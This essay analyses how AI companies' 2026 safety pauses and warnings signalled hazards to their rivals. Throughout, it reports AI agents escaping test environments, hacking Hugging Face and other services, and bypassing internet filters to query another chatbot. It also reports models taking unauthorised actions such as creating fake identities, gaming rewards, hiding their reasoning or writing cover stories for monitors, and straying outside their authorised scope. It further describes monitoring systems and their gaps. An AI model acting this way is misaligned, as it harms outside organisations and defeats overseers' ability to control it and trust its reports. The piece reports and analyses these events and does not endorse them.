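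Google treated the skill as both a danger and a selling point. Popa and Flynn advertised Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as a cheaper alternative to large cybersecurity models. In a test on the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, it found 55 confirmed flaws, compared with 36 for Claude Opus 4.6. In September, SC Media reported that the model's successor had scored 86.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding flaws in software, and had beaten Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had helped make the skill something developers could compete on by including CyberGym results in the Mythos system card.

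A rival might build a model with this skill because it took Anthropic's warning seriously. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that defenders had about six months before open-weight models, which anyone can download, caught up at finding flaws. If he was right, criminals would soon have similar tools whatever the leading companies did, and defenders would need good ones first. A rival might also build such a model because it wanted the business, and in either case it might sell the model only to vetted customers.

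The system card also warned of a defect. Anthropic reported that its models had on rare occasions taken actions that were clearly off limits, and even more rarely had seemed to hide what they had done. The company judged the risk from this kind of behaviour to be very low but higher than for earlier models. It was also alarmed that the industry was heading quickly towards superhuman systems without stronger safety measures. This warning described little that rivals would want for themselves, but the cyber programmes that OpenAI and Google announced dealt with misuse by people rather than misbehaviour by the models.

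### The commercial release in June

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted this with April, when the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. A sceptic could argue that Anthropic must have exaggerated the danger if it could sell such a model so soon, and that the April warning had served as advertising for it.

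Anthropic said it now had safeguards that made a public release safe. Fable 5 redirects certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company had tested Fable 5 internally and with outside testers who tried to defeat its safeguards. She acknowledged that Fable 5 would at first redirect some legitimate scientific and security work. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

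This answer fits what Anthropic said in April. The company had no plans to make Mythos Preview itself generally available, but WaveSpeedAI quotes it as saying it eventually wanted users to be able to "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". The June release therefore didn't break a promise, though few people probably expected it so soon.

Google's tests give some evidence that safeguards had become stricter. When Popa and Flynn compared cyber models on Chrome's code in July, they left out competitors' models newer than Opus 4.6 because those models refused the task. The refusals also show that the safeguards can stop customers from doing legitimate security work, but not whether a determined attacker could get around them.

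It is less clear why Anthropic needed the nine weeks. OpenAI had been sending suspicious requests to a weaker model since February, so the basic method wasn't new. Anthropic may have needed time to make it reliable enough for a more capable model. It may also have decided that the hold was achieving less, because GPT-5.5 had nearly matched Mythos Preview by May and the Glasswing partners had already had two months to make repairs. It presumably also wanted the revenue. Rivals couldn't tell how much each reason mattered.

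In April, rivals had to judge the warning without knowing how long Anthropic would withhold the model. The next time Anthropic calls a model too dangerous to release, they may expect it to sell a version with more safeguards within a few months. They would then assume that Anthropic was giving up less by withholding the model, and would have more reason to wait for outside testers to confirm the danger before changing their own plans.

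## OpenAI's slowdowns of August and September 2026

Anthropic kept training new models while it withheld Mythos Preview, but OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and much more in September. Both pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on computers, had got around their restrictions. Rivals could react to those incidents, to OpenAI's decision to slow down, or to neither.

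### The July break-in

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills. According to Fortune (2026), they broke out of a controlled test environment and also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

OpenAI concluded that its models were capable and persistent enough to exploit weaknesses across several computer systems unless strong safeguards stopped them. It expected many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach the same level soon, which would make the danger common to all of them. But OpenAI's precautions had also been weak, because it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. A rival could check its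 own monitoring for the same gap, whatever it thought about the wider danger.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon reopened a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could restart. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

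That two-week pause was apparently over before OpenAI announced it, so a rival that might have waited too had no chance to. As with the first Claude, outsiders heard about a sacrifice the company had already made, but they had to take its word for it.

### Astra and the postponed training run

OpenAI's second reason to slow down was Astra, its next flagship model, which had played no part in the July attack. On 7 August the company announced that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, one step above the "High" rating it had given GPT-5.3-Codex in February. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

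Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its own risk framework required. Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on a model because of the model's hacking skill. OpenAI had first published the framework in 2023, so it was less free to time a warning to suit itself. But it ran the tests and set the rating, and it could have rewritten its rules, as Anthropic had done with its promise to pause.

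On 18 August OpenAI said that its largest planned RL run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold. The Astra work had to move to more secure computers before it could resume, with safety research given priority. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify them.

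OpenAI published one figure, an estimate that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Chips that could once have run 120 tasks would now run 100 and use the remaining time to check them. OpenAI required this monitoring for all RL training and testing that involved tools, on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which came before Astra. A company that only wanted to look cautious would have little reason to accept an expense that continues after the pause ends. But monitoring also protects OpenAI from another embarrassing break-in, so it might be worth the money even to a company that cared little about the wider danger.

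OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs, as it explained four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). If the hold began when OpenAI traced the July attack, it lasted 39 days. It may have delayed OpenAI's progress by much less than that, because the run was only planned in July and might not have been due to start until August.

In the same post, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. In tests led by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI had also checked whether its models would repeat what its agents had done in July. It gave them extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in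 none.

The description of the test was more useful to rivals than the news of a pause, because they could build a similar test for their own models. Astra's clean record is weaker evidence, because OpenAI designed the test itself and had drawn on the July incident when preparing Astra.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, just under four weeks after announcing the slowdown, and limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. It had not set a public release date, so outsiders couldn't tell how late the model was.

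### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around the company's internet restrictions. Its task was to search for information in a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network filtering and questioned another company's chatbot through it. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Under the system OpenAI had described in August, they were supposed to pause suspicious activity if they could not rule out a problem within 30 minutes.

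OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences further. It also gave up training the model involved. According to OpenAI, the agent had behaved this way even though the reward system correctly penalised the behaviour. This matters to any rival that relies on similar penalties to constrain its models.

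This pause was broader than the one in the summer but probably shorter. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The 11 days must start on 20 September, the day of the incident. OpenAI stopped the affected run first and then decided on the wider pause, which it announced by 25 September, so most of the work stopped for between six and 11 days.

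A competitor that relied on OpenAI's public statements would have thought the pause lasted longer than it did. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the announcement of the restart to 23 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed. The competitor would therefore have believed for about four weeks that OpenAI's most advanced training was on hold. If it had delayed its own training in response, OpenAI would already have been training again for most of that time.

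During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and used weaknesses to reach the live internet, though none found an easy route that also hid its activity from the monitors. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites and programs use. OpenAI reported it, and Brotli's maintainers published a record of the flaw and released updated versions. Any rival that used Brotli in its training systems could then fix that flaw without guessing what the pause meant. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in an earlier review.

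OpenAI also held back a finished product. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. At the start of the month, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its scope. The news suggested that an improvement in one version might not carry over to the next, and rivals could have the same difficulty. But the report included no failure rate for rivals to compare with their own results, and a company may also want to drop a model that has disappointed it in other ways.

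### Anthropic's summer pauses

Anthropic halted external evaluations of its models' cyber skills on 23 July, three days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's own agents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations' systems during badly configured evaluations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had therefore stopped the same kind of work that had gone wrong. Pausing these tests does not by itself slow the development of new capabilities.

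Anthropic also had evidence from outside the company. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded during cyber tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Anthropic could therefore learn about this hazard from its own models. The difference doesn't prove that Anthropic's model was worse, because the number of incidents depends on how long and how hard AISI tested each model.

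In public, though, Anthropic initially said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said this on 14 August, a week after OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on Astra, and calls it a reversal of the two companies' usual roles.

In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. OpenAI had announced its own RL pause only 13 days earlier, so Anthropic's had probably begun first and may already have been under way on 14 August. The two statements are compatible, because a company can stop using some training environments while still working on the model. But anyone who compared the companies' announcements in mid-August would have concluded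 that OpenAI was slowing down and Anthropic was not.

Anthropic also described a monitoring tool that Fortune (2026) judged similar to OpenAI's. OpenAI's system relies on staff to pause suspicious activity, whereas Anthropic's scans a model's actions as it works, automatically blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI published its description two weeks before Fortune's report, which left Anthropic enough time to borrow an idea but very little to build a working system. Since the designs differ and both companies had just had similar accidents, Anthropic probably developed its tool independently.

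### Amodei's call to slow the frontier

On 12 September Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for having changed his mind over the previous few months. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. The second was the July break-in.

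Amodei accepted that the attack had done little damage, but he worried that a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could do far more. He thought that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a large network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not derive this forecast from any test of current models. But a rival wouldn't need to accept it to be concerned, because the rival could examine what the agents had already done.

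Amodei also tried to stop other companies from dismissing the attack as OpenAI's mistake. Similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and he wanted every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Airbus did something like this when it changed its batteries after the fires on Boeing's aircraft. If AI companies did the same, they would respond to a rival's accident itself, so it would matter less whether that rival slowed down.

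He had opposed a pause in 2023 because he thought developers would have little use for the extra time. Models then could not deceive people or attack computers to any significant degree, so he compared studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models could teach researchers a great deal about how AI goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the danger. This argument gives a rival a reason to slow down that doesn't depend on finding a particular fault.

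Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and the governments of those countries would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei made clear that pacing did not mean halting training. The essay therefore proposed a joint slowdown but did not promise that Anthropic would slow down if others refused.

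### How Altman and Musk answered

Altman agreed publicly that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report from 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, that Altman had told his staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers. The essay therefore cannot have been what first persuaded him.

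By 14 September Altman was also saying that the shift towards safety would have downsides but would be worth it. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he wanted to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, he and Brockman still thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI, with limits on how capable it became relative to people.

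Altman had talked to his staff about slowing down together with competitors. But nine days after that report, OpenAI had another incident, caused by a fault in its own systems, and paused most of its frontier work without waiting for any competitor to join it.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, answered Amodei's essay by posting that "Dario is right". He gave up nothing by saying so, and the post did not commit xAI to postponing anything. xAI had released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, five days after OpenAI announced the slowdown of Astra, but it must have finished most of the work on that model before the announcement.

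### Google and Meta

The head of Google DeepMind had also endorsed Amodei's call. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google's most senior AI executives, wanted to ship Gemini 4 quickly. On 30 September, while OpenAI's training was still on hold, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model.

Despite the timing, Google can't have started work on Gemini 4 Argon to exploit OpenAI's September pause, since a frontier model takes far longer than ten days to train and test. Google might have moved the announcement forward by a few days, but it had a strong reason to hurry anyway because it had fallen behind its rivals earlier in the year. The pause is also a poor explanation for Google's initial restrictions on access to the model, since Google had already been limiting access to its cyber models since July.

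Musk had endorsed a general slowdown without announcing any change at xAI. On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry didn't need one, and pointed out that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

Zuckerberg may have meant that each company can be trusted to deal with its own problems. The delay of Muse somewhat supports that view, although Meta described a postponed launch, not necessarily slower training. Before OpenAI announced its RL pause, Meta had also reported that its models had escaped a test environment in much the same way as OpenAI's. The escape would have been reason enough to delay Muse, so the delay is not good evidence that Meta was following OpenAI's example.

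### The reaction in China

Chinese developers had more reason to be suspicious of Amodei's essay. He described a coordinated slowdown as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead in AI, and warned that a company that declined to build AI might leave it to authoritarian powers. His plan included democratic countries first and China later. The *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, gave the essay a hostile reading.

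By Crawford and Sobel's reasoning, the essay was a poor way to warn China. Amodei openly wanted the United States to stay ahead, so a Chinese company had to consider that he might call for caution whether or not there was danger. The company had less reason to doubt the July attack, because Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI did and had nothing obvious to gain from reporting a break-in to its own systems.

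There is little sign that Chinese companies slowed down. DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V4 Flash model on 21 August, three days after OpenAI's announcement. As with Grok 4.6, the timing is almost no evidence of what DeepSeek decided after it heard the news. OpenAI's pauses were also too short to test whether Chinese developers would slow down simply because they had fewer new American models to learn from.

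### What the dates rule out

A rival can't have copied a slowdown it hadn't heard about, so the order of events rules out some explanations of what OpenAI's competitors did.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Traces the Hugging Face attack to its own agents | |
| 23 July | | Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations |
| 30 July | | Anthropic discloses break-ins by its own models |
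| 7 August | Announces slower work on Astra | |
| 12 August | | xAI releases Grok 4.6 |
| 14 August | | Anthropic says it does not need to pause its most capable models |
| 18 August | Announces the two-week RL pause and the hold on its largest run | |
| 21 August | | DeepSeek releases an experimental model |
| 28 August | Restarts the largest run | |
| 31 August | | Anthropic says it paused some RL environments for several weeks |
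| 3 September | Begins to release Astra | |
| 12 September | | Amodei calls for a slower pace |
| 15 September | | Zuckerberg cites the delay of Muse |
| 20 September | Stops a training run, then pauses most frontier work | |
| 30 September | | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon |
| 1 October | Resumes training | |

Anthropic halted its external evaluations 15 days before OpenAI announced that it was slowing Astra and 26 days before OpenAI disclosed the RL pause, so it was not responding to either announcement. OpenAI had stopped some work right after the incident, and Anthropic's staff might have heard about that privately, since researchers at the two companies know one another. But Anthropic had simpler reasons to act, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and Anthropic's own evaluations had led to break-ins.

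Amodei's September essay is the best candidate for a genuine response to OpenAI's restraint. In mid-August Anthropic said that it did not need to pause. OpenAI then announced its RL pause, and 29 days after Anthropic's statement, Amodei, its chief executive, called on the whole industry to slow down. This was a smaller change of position than it appears, because the August statement was about Anthropic's own safeguards and the essay was about the pace of the industry.

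Amodei's essay also appeared two weeks after OpenAI had restarted its largest run, and he did not give OpenAI's restraint as one of his two reasons. To describe how the agents behaved, he cited an outside investigation of the July attack, published by METR on 26 August. That detailed account of what the agents had done is more likely to have influenced him than the news that OpenAI had delayed some training.

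OpenAI's slowdown could have influenced Amodei in a different way, by reducing the competitive disadvantage of caution for Anthropic. A company gives up less by calling for a slower pace when its main competitor has just slowed down and said it might do so again. The dates are consistent with this explanation, and Amodei would have had little reason to mention it.

Bayes' rule also suggests that rivals learned less from the slowdown than from the break-in. In the earlier example, a slowdown raised a rival's estimate of the chance of a serious hazard from 20% to 64%. If the break-in had already convinced the rival that the chance was 90%, then under the same assumptions about how often OpenAI would slow down, news of the slowdown would raise the estimate to about 98%. If OpenAI would have paused half the time even without a serious hazard, to make repairs and calm its critics, the estimate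 would rise only to 93%.

An unnamed source made a similar point to Axios in early August, more than a week before OpenAI disclosed the RL pause. The source said the Hugging Face incident had started a broader change in how AI companies thought about building larger models safely.

### Other reasons OpenAI might have had

OpenAI had to repair its systems whether or not it wanted to warn anybody. Its agents had attacked outside organisations, and a company in that position would probably stop some work until it understood what had gone wrong. This is the simplest explanation for the summer pause. It suggests that OpenAI thought the fault was serious, but OpenAI could have paused for this reason without believing that its competitors were in danger too.

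Another possible explanation is that OpenAI was short of chips. It could have postponed its largest run, used its chips to serve customers, and presented the delay as a safety measure. It would then resemble the bluffer in the earlier example who lost little by slowing down because its training run had already failed. But a company short of chips would not want to use a fifth more computing power on monitoring, and OpenAI restarted the run only ten days after announcing the hold. A shortage might have made the decision easier, but it does little to explain why OpenAI rebuilt its research environments.

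OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing for stock-market listings, which gave them reasons both to speed up and to slow down. Delaying Astra was risky because investors like new products, but a second attack on outside companies just before the share sale could have been much worse. OpenAI may have judged that a few weeks of caution would protect the listing. It could have reached that conclusion only if it thought another attack was reasonably likely, so this motive is compatible with a real hazard. Michael Burry suspected AI companies of seeking publicity, which would be a reason to talk about danger but not to stop training.

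Political pressure probably mattered as well. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra, a White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release. This suggests that officials hadn't ordered the delay, though a company can act voluntarily because it expects an order. Since July OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them could complain to regulators or sue. Altman's wish to maintain confidence in American AI companies is also partly political. A rival that hadn't attacked anyone would face less of this pressure, so it could understand why OpenAI had paused without feeling that it had to do the same.

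None of these motives explains well why OpenAI gave up the model from the 20 September incident. A company short of chips would want to keep work it had already paid for, and one that mainly wanted to reassure investors or officials could have fixed the network, tested it and continued the same run. Unless the training had been going badly anyway, OpenAI seems to have doubted that it could trust the model.

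## Anthropic's postponed training run of November 2026

When Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had postponed a training run, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI had stopped training in September because one of its agents had got past its internet restrictions, so rivals could connect that pause to a known failure. With Anthropic's postponement, they had to decide how much to infer from an unexplained precaution.

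### What Anthropic stopped and what it continued

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei promised to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by ..." (Sambad English, *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*). According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model) and its models' alignment (how reliably they act as people intend).

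These aims help explain why Anthropic delayed pretraining in particular. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is improving its pretraining data. The clusters protect a new model best if they are ready before its weights exist, and the improved data has to be ready before pretraining starts.

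Anthropic also held back models that it had already trained. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Sambad English describes a narrower postponement, covering some models that had not met the company's standards for more capable systems. The narrower account fits the timeline better, because Anthropic had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Anthropic separately limited its staff's use of one model while testing continued.

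Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on improving later models (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Amodei calls the wait experimental and may lengthen it. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that he compares it to the control rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

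| Measure | What Anthropic stopped | What it continued |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The next model's main run, until at least January | Smaller-scale research |
| Release hold | General release of some advanced models | Sales of its current models |
| 14-day wait | Capability research using a newly trained frontier model | Safety and security work with that model |
| Staff transfers | Capability work by more than 100 people, besides dozens who had already moved | Capability work by the remaining staff |

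The transferred staff come mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). Mathur notes that they include some senior team leaders. The transfers may slow Anthropic's capability work even after the run begins.

Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that the smaller-scale research will make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it. Developers use small training runs to test ideas cheaply, so the January run may start from a better design than the November run would have. If the extra experiments recover a third of the lost time, the six-week delay sets Anthropic back by four weeks.

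The 14-day wait is probably an even smaller setback. Researchers can keep using the previous model, so they lose only the extra help the new one would have given them. If the new model would have made research 10% faster, they lose about a day and a half of progress by waiting 14 days. At the same rate, they would lose six to nine days over the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The wait would be a large setback only if each new model sped up research enormously, which is the situation Amodei designed it for.

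### What Amodei denied

Anthropic's summer pauses had followed break-ins by its own models, and competitors knew what the company was trying to fix. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved some 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and required each reassigned team to meet security criteria before returning to its old work.

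In November only Amodei's denial was available, and news organisations paraphrased it differently. According to the Associated Press, he said that no specific security incident or concern was behind the delay. Mathur reported that he ruled out an incident "or a credible concern that one had occurred", and Lotz used similar wording. In this second version, Amodei denied only that Anthropic was reacting to an actual or suspected break-in or escape, which leaves open whether staff had seen worrying behaviour in tests. A company that wants better alignment before it trains a more capable model presumably thinks its present methods are not good enough for that model.

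A competitor could therefore believe Amodei and still suspect that Anthropic had a problem. Six days earlier, it had received a reason to suspect one.

### The employees' fears

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, who described these models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

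The sources described two technical problems. First, more capable models get better at earning rewards by cheating during reinforcement learning, and may bypass safety restrictions to do it. Second, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their step-by-step reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people checking it. Developers read this reasoning, which models write out before they answer, to catch a model that is planning to break the rules.

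Both problems are likely to be shared hazards, because the sources came from two competing companies and every frontier developer uses reinforcement learning. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI publicly acknowledged part of the second problem on 30 November, when it wrote that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. Mathur reports that before Anthropic adopts a major change to its training methods, it now assesses whether the change would make a model harder to monitor. A rival could copy that check without knowing anything else about the delay.

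The report is weaker evidence of how serious the problems are. It names no models and gives no failure rates. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a journalist. Some of those who did feared that executives would put profits before safety, so they had a reason to apply public pressure.

Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, adds that these employees work with far more computing power than the public does. He cites an Anthropic research run that used 31 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, in about 36 hours. A customer who used a $200-a-month plan to its limit would get about a tenth of that in the same time. Employees may therefore have seen dangers that outsiders haven't, and outsiders can't repeat their work to check. Engineers at Google or Meta are better placed to check, because they can examine their own powerful unreleased models.

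### What a rival could infer from the two together

Bayes' rule shows roughly how much each piece of news should matter. Suppose again that a rival puts the chance of a serious hazard in Anthropic's newest models at 20%. It thinks employees would be twice as likely to raise such an alarm if the hazard were real, so the Axios report raises its estimate to 33%. It also thinks that Anthropic, as a cautious company, would postpone a run 70% of the time if the hazard were real and 50% of the time if it were not. The postponement then raises the estimate from 33% to 41%. Without the employees' account, it would have raised the estimate only from 20% to 26%.

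Even 41% may be too high, because this calculation treats the leaks and the delay as independent evidence. If the same worries inside Anthropic led to both, a rival that counts them separately is partly counting the same evidence twice.

The employees' alarm probably didn't cause the delay. Anthropic's prospectus had disclosed in October that a pretraining run was more than a month late, and the company's spokesperson told Mills that delays to pretraining had allowed for more security. If all these statements refer to the same run, Anthropic chose the delay well before 24 November, and a competitor that had read the prospectus learned little on 30 November except the reason. The bad publicity could still have influenced when Amodei explained the decision and how much he said.

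A rival could also conclude that Anthropic is far ahead. Mills reports that both companies have unreleased models much more powerful than the ones they sell. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Parekh points out that mathematicians are still debating what was achieved. A company with such a model might feel able to wait six weeks, and its competitors might feel they had to keep going.

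*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) notes a more specific rumour, reported the day before the essay, that Anthropic would soon publish a paper on how its models can break encryption. If a model could break the encryption people rely on, Anthropic would have a very good reason to guard its weights more closely. Anthropic has since published the paper and said that the work has no real-world consequences, so this probably doesn't explain the delay. Other developers can read the paper and judge the work for themselves.

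Amodei seems to have been addressing lawmakers rather than rival engineers. He describes the company's measures as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles", meaning his five principles for American legislation. The measures are meant to show that Anthropic would accept the rules it recommends. They may succeed at that even if other developers learn nothing about the models from them.

Other developers also can't learn about hazards from the routine 14-day wait, because Anthropic will apply it to every new frontier model, alarming or not. They would learn more if Anthropic made one model wait much longer than the rest and disclosed this. Similarly, an extension in January would be better evidence of trouble than the original delay. Anthropic chose January because it hoped to be ready by then, so an extension would suggest that the safety work was harder than expected, unless late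 chips or a staff shortage had held up the run.

### What six weeks may cost

If Anthropic is three months ahead of other American developers and recovers a third of the six weeks it lost, it gives up nearly a third of its lead. Losing the full six weeks would use up 12% to 23% of its lead over Chinese developers who are six to twelve months behind.

Anthropic probably wasn't three months ahead of its American competitors, at least in the models it sells. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) promised frontier-level performance in complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Artificial Analysis independently scored Neon at 61 on its general index of model intelligence, third behind Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. On the firm's index for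 coding agents, Neon scored 59 and Anthropic's best models scored 58. Neon cost $6.86 per coding task, compared with $12.61 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $15.47 for Fable 5.2.

Google launched four models in seven weeks, which is about how long Anthropic has postponed one training run. But the fourth, Neon, scored only one point more than the model before it. Frequent launches don't necessarily mean a developer is advancing quickly, and these scores don't measure any company's unreleased models.

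Some customers switch quickly when a competitor improves. Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026) reports on spending at OpenRouter, a platform where developers can choose among several hundred models. On one Sunday after Neon's launch, users spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026. A month earlier, Google had received about a quarter of what users spent on the two companies' models. The article also cites an outside estimate that annualised revenue from Antigravity, Google's coding platform, had grown by almost 65% in four weeks, to $590 million.

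The threat is probably smaller than it looks on OpenRouter, because users there can change models more easily than a large company can. Google was also selling the previous model, Gemini 4 Carbon, at half price until 30 November, which may have attracted some OpenRouter users temporarily. Among businesses that buy direct access to models, Anthropic still had 55% of spending and Google 9%, according to Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic.

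Anthropic's delay can't have caused any of this, because it won't affect sales until the postponed model would have gone on sale, probably some months into 2027. The figures are more useful as a guide to what Anthropic risks if Google or OpenAI has a clearly better model for a few weeks next year. It could lose many of the customers who switch most readily, but perhaps few of its largest.

The release hold costs Anthropic money sooner, because the company has already paid to train those models and can't yet sell them widely. Scripps News quotes Amodei as writing of "costly delays" to launches inside and outside the company. But Anthropic can still use a withheld model for its own research, subject to its new limits, so the hold reduces revenue more than it slows progress.

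### What Anthropic may gain

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. They had traded only since 19 November, when the company raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Scripps News puts the company's value at $2 trillion on the first day of trading and around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, so the rise added roughly $200 billion. In the fictional news report discussed earlier, a full halt cost Anthropic about that much.

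The delay may not have caused the rise. Technology shares had been falling sharply, so part of the rise could have been a recovery. On the morning of the Axios report, Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offering price for the first time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. If investors did react to the essay, they may have thought a six-week delay was worth accepting for a lower chance of a disastrous accident.

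The rise matters to rivals because a company has reason to announce a delay that investors reward, whether or not it has found any danger. But if the prospectus refers to the same run, Anthropic's executives chose the delay before the listing, when they could hardly have counted on a 15.9% rise. They could have expected the delay to help the company's reputation, which needed some repair. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, observes that the announcement came amid growing criticism from the AI safety community, once Anthropic's closest ally.

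The security work would be worth doing for commercial reasons alone, since even a company with no fear of its models would want to stop competitors from stealing them. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it plans to move more of its research into protected clusters to keep its algorithms secret.

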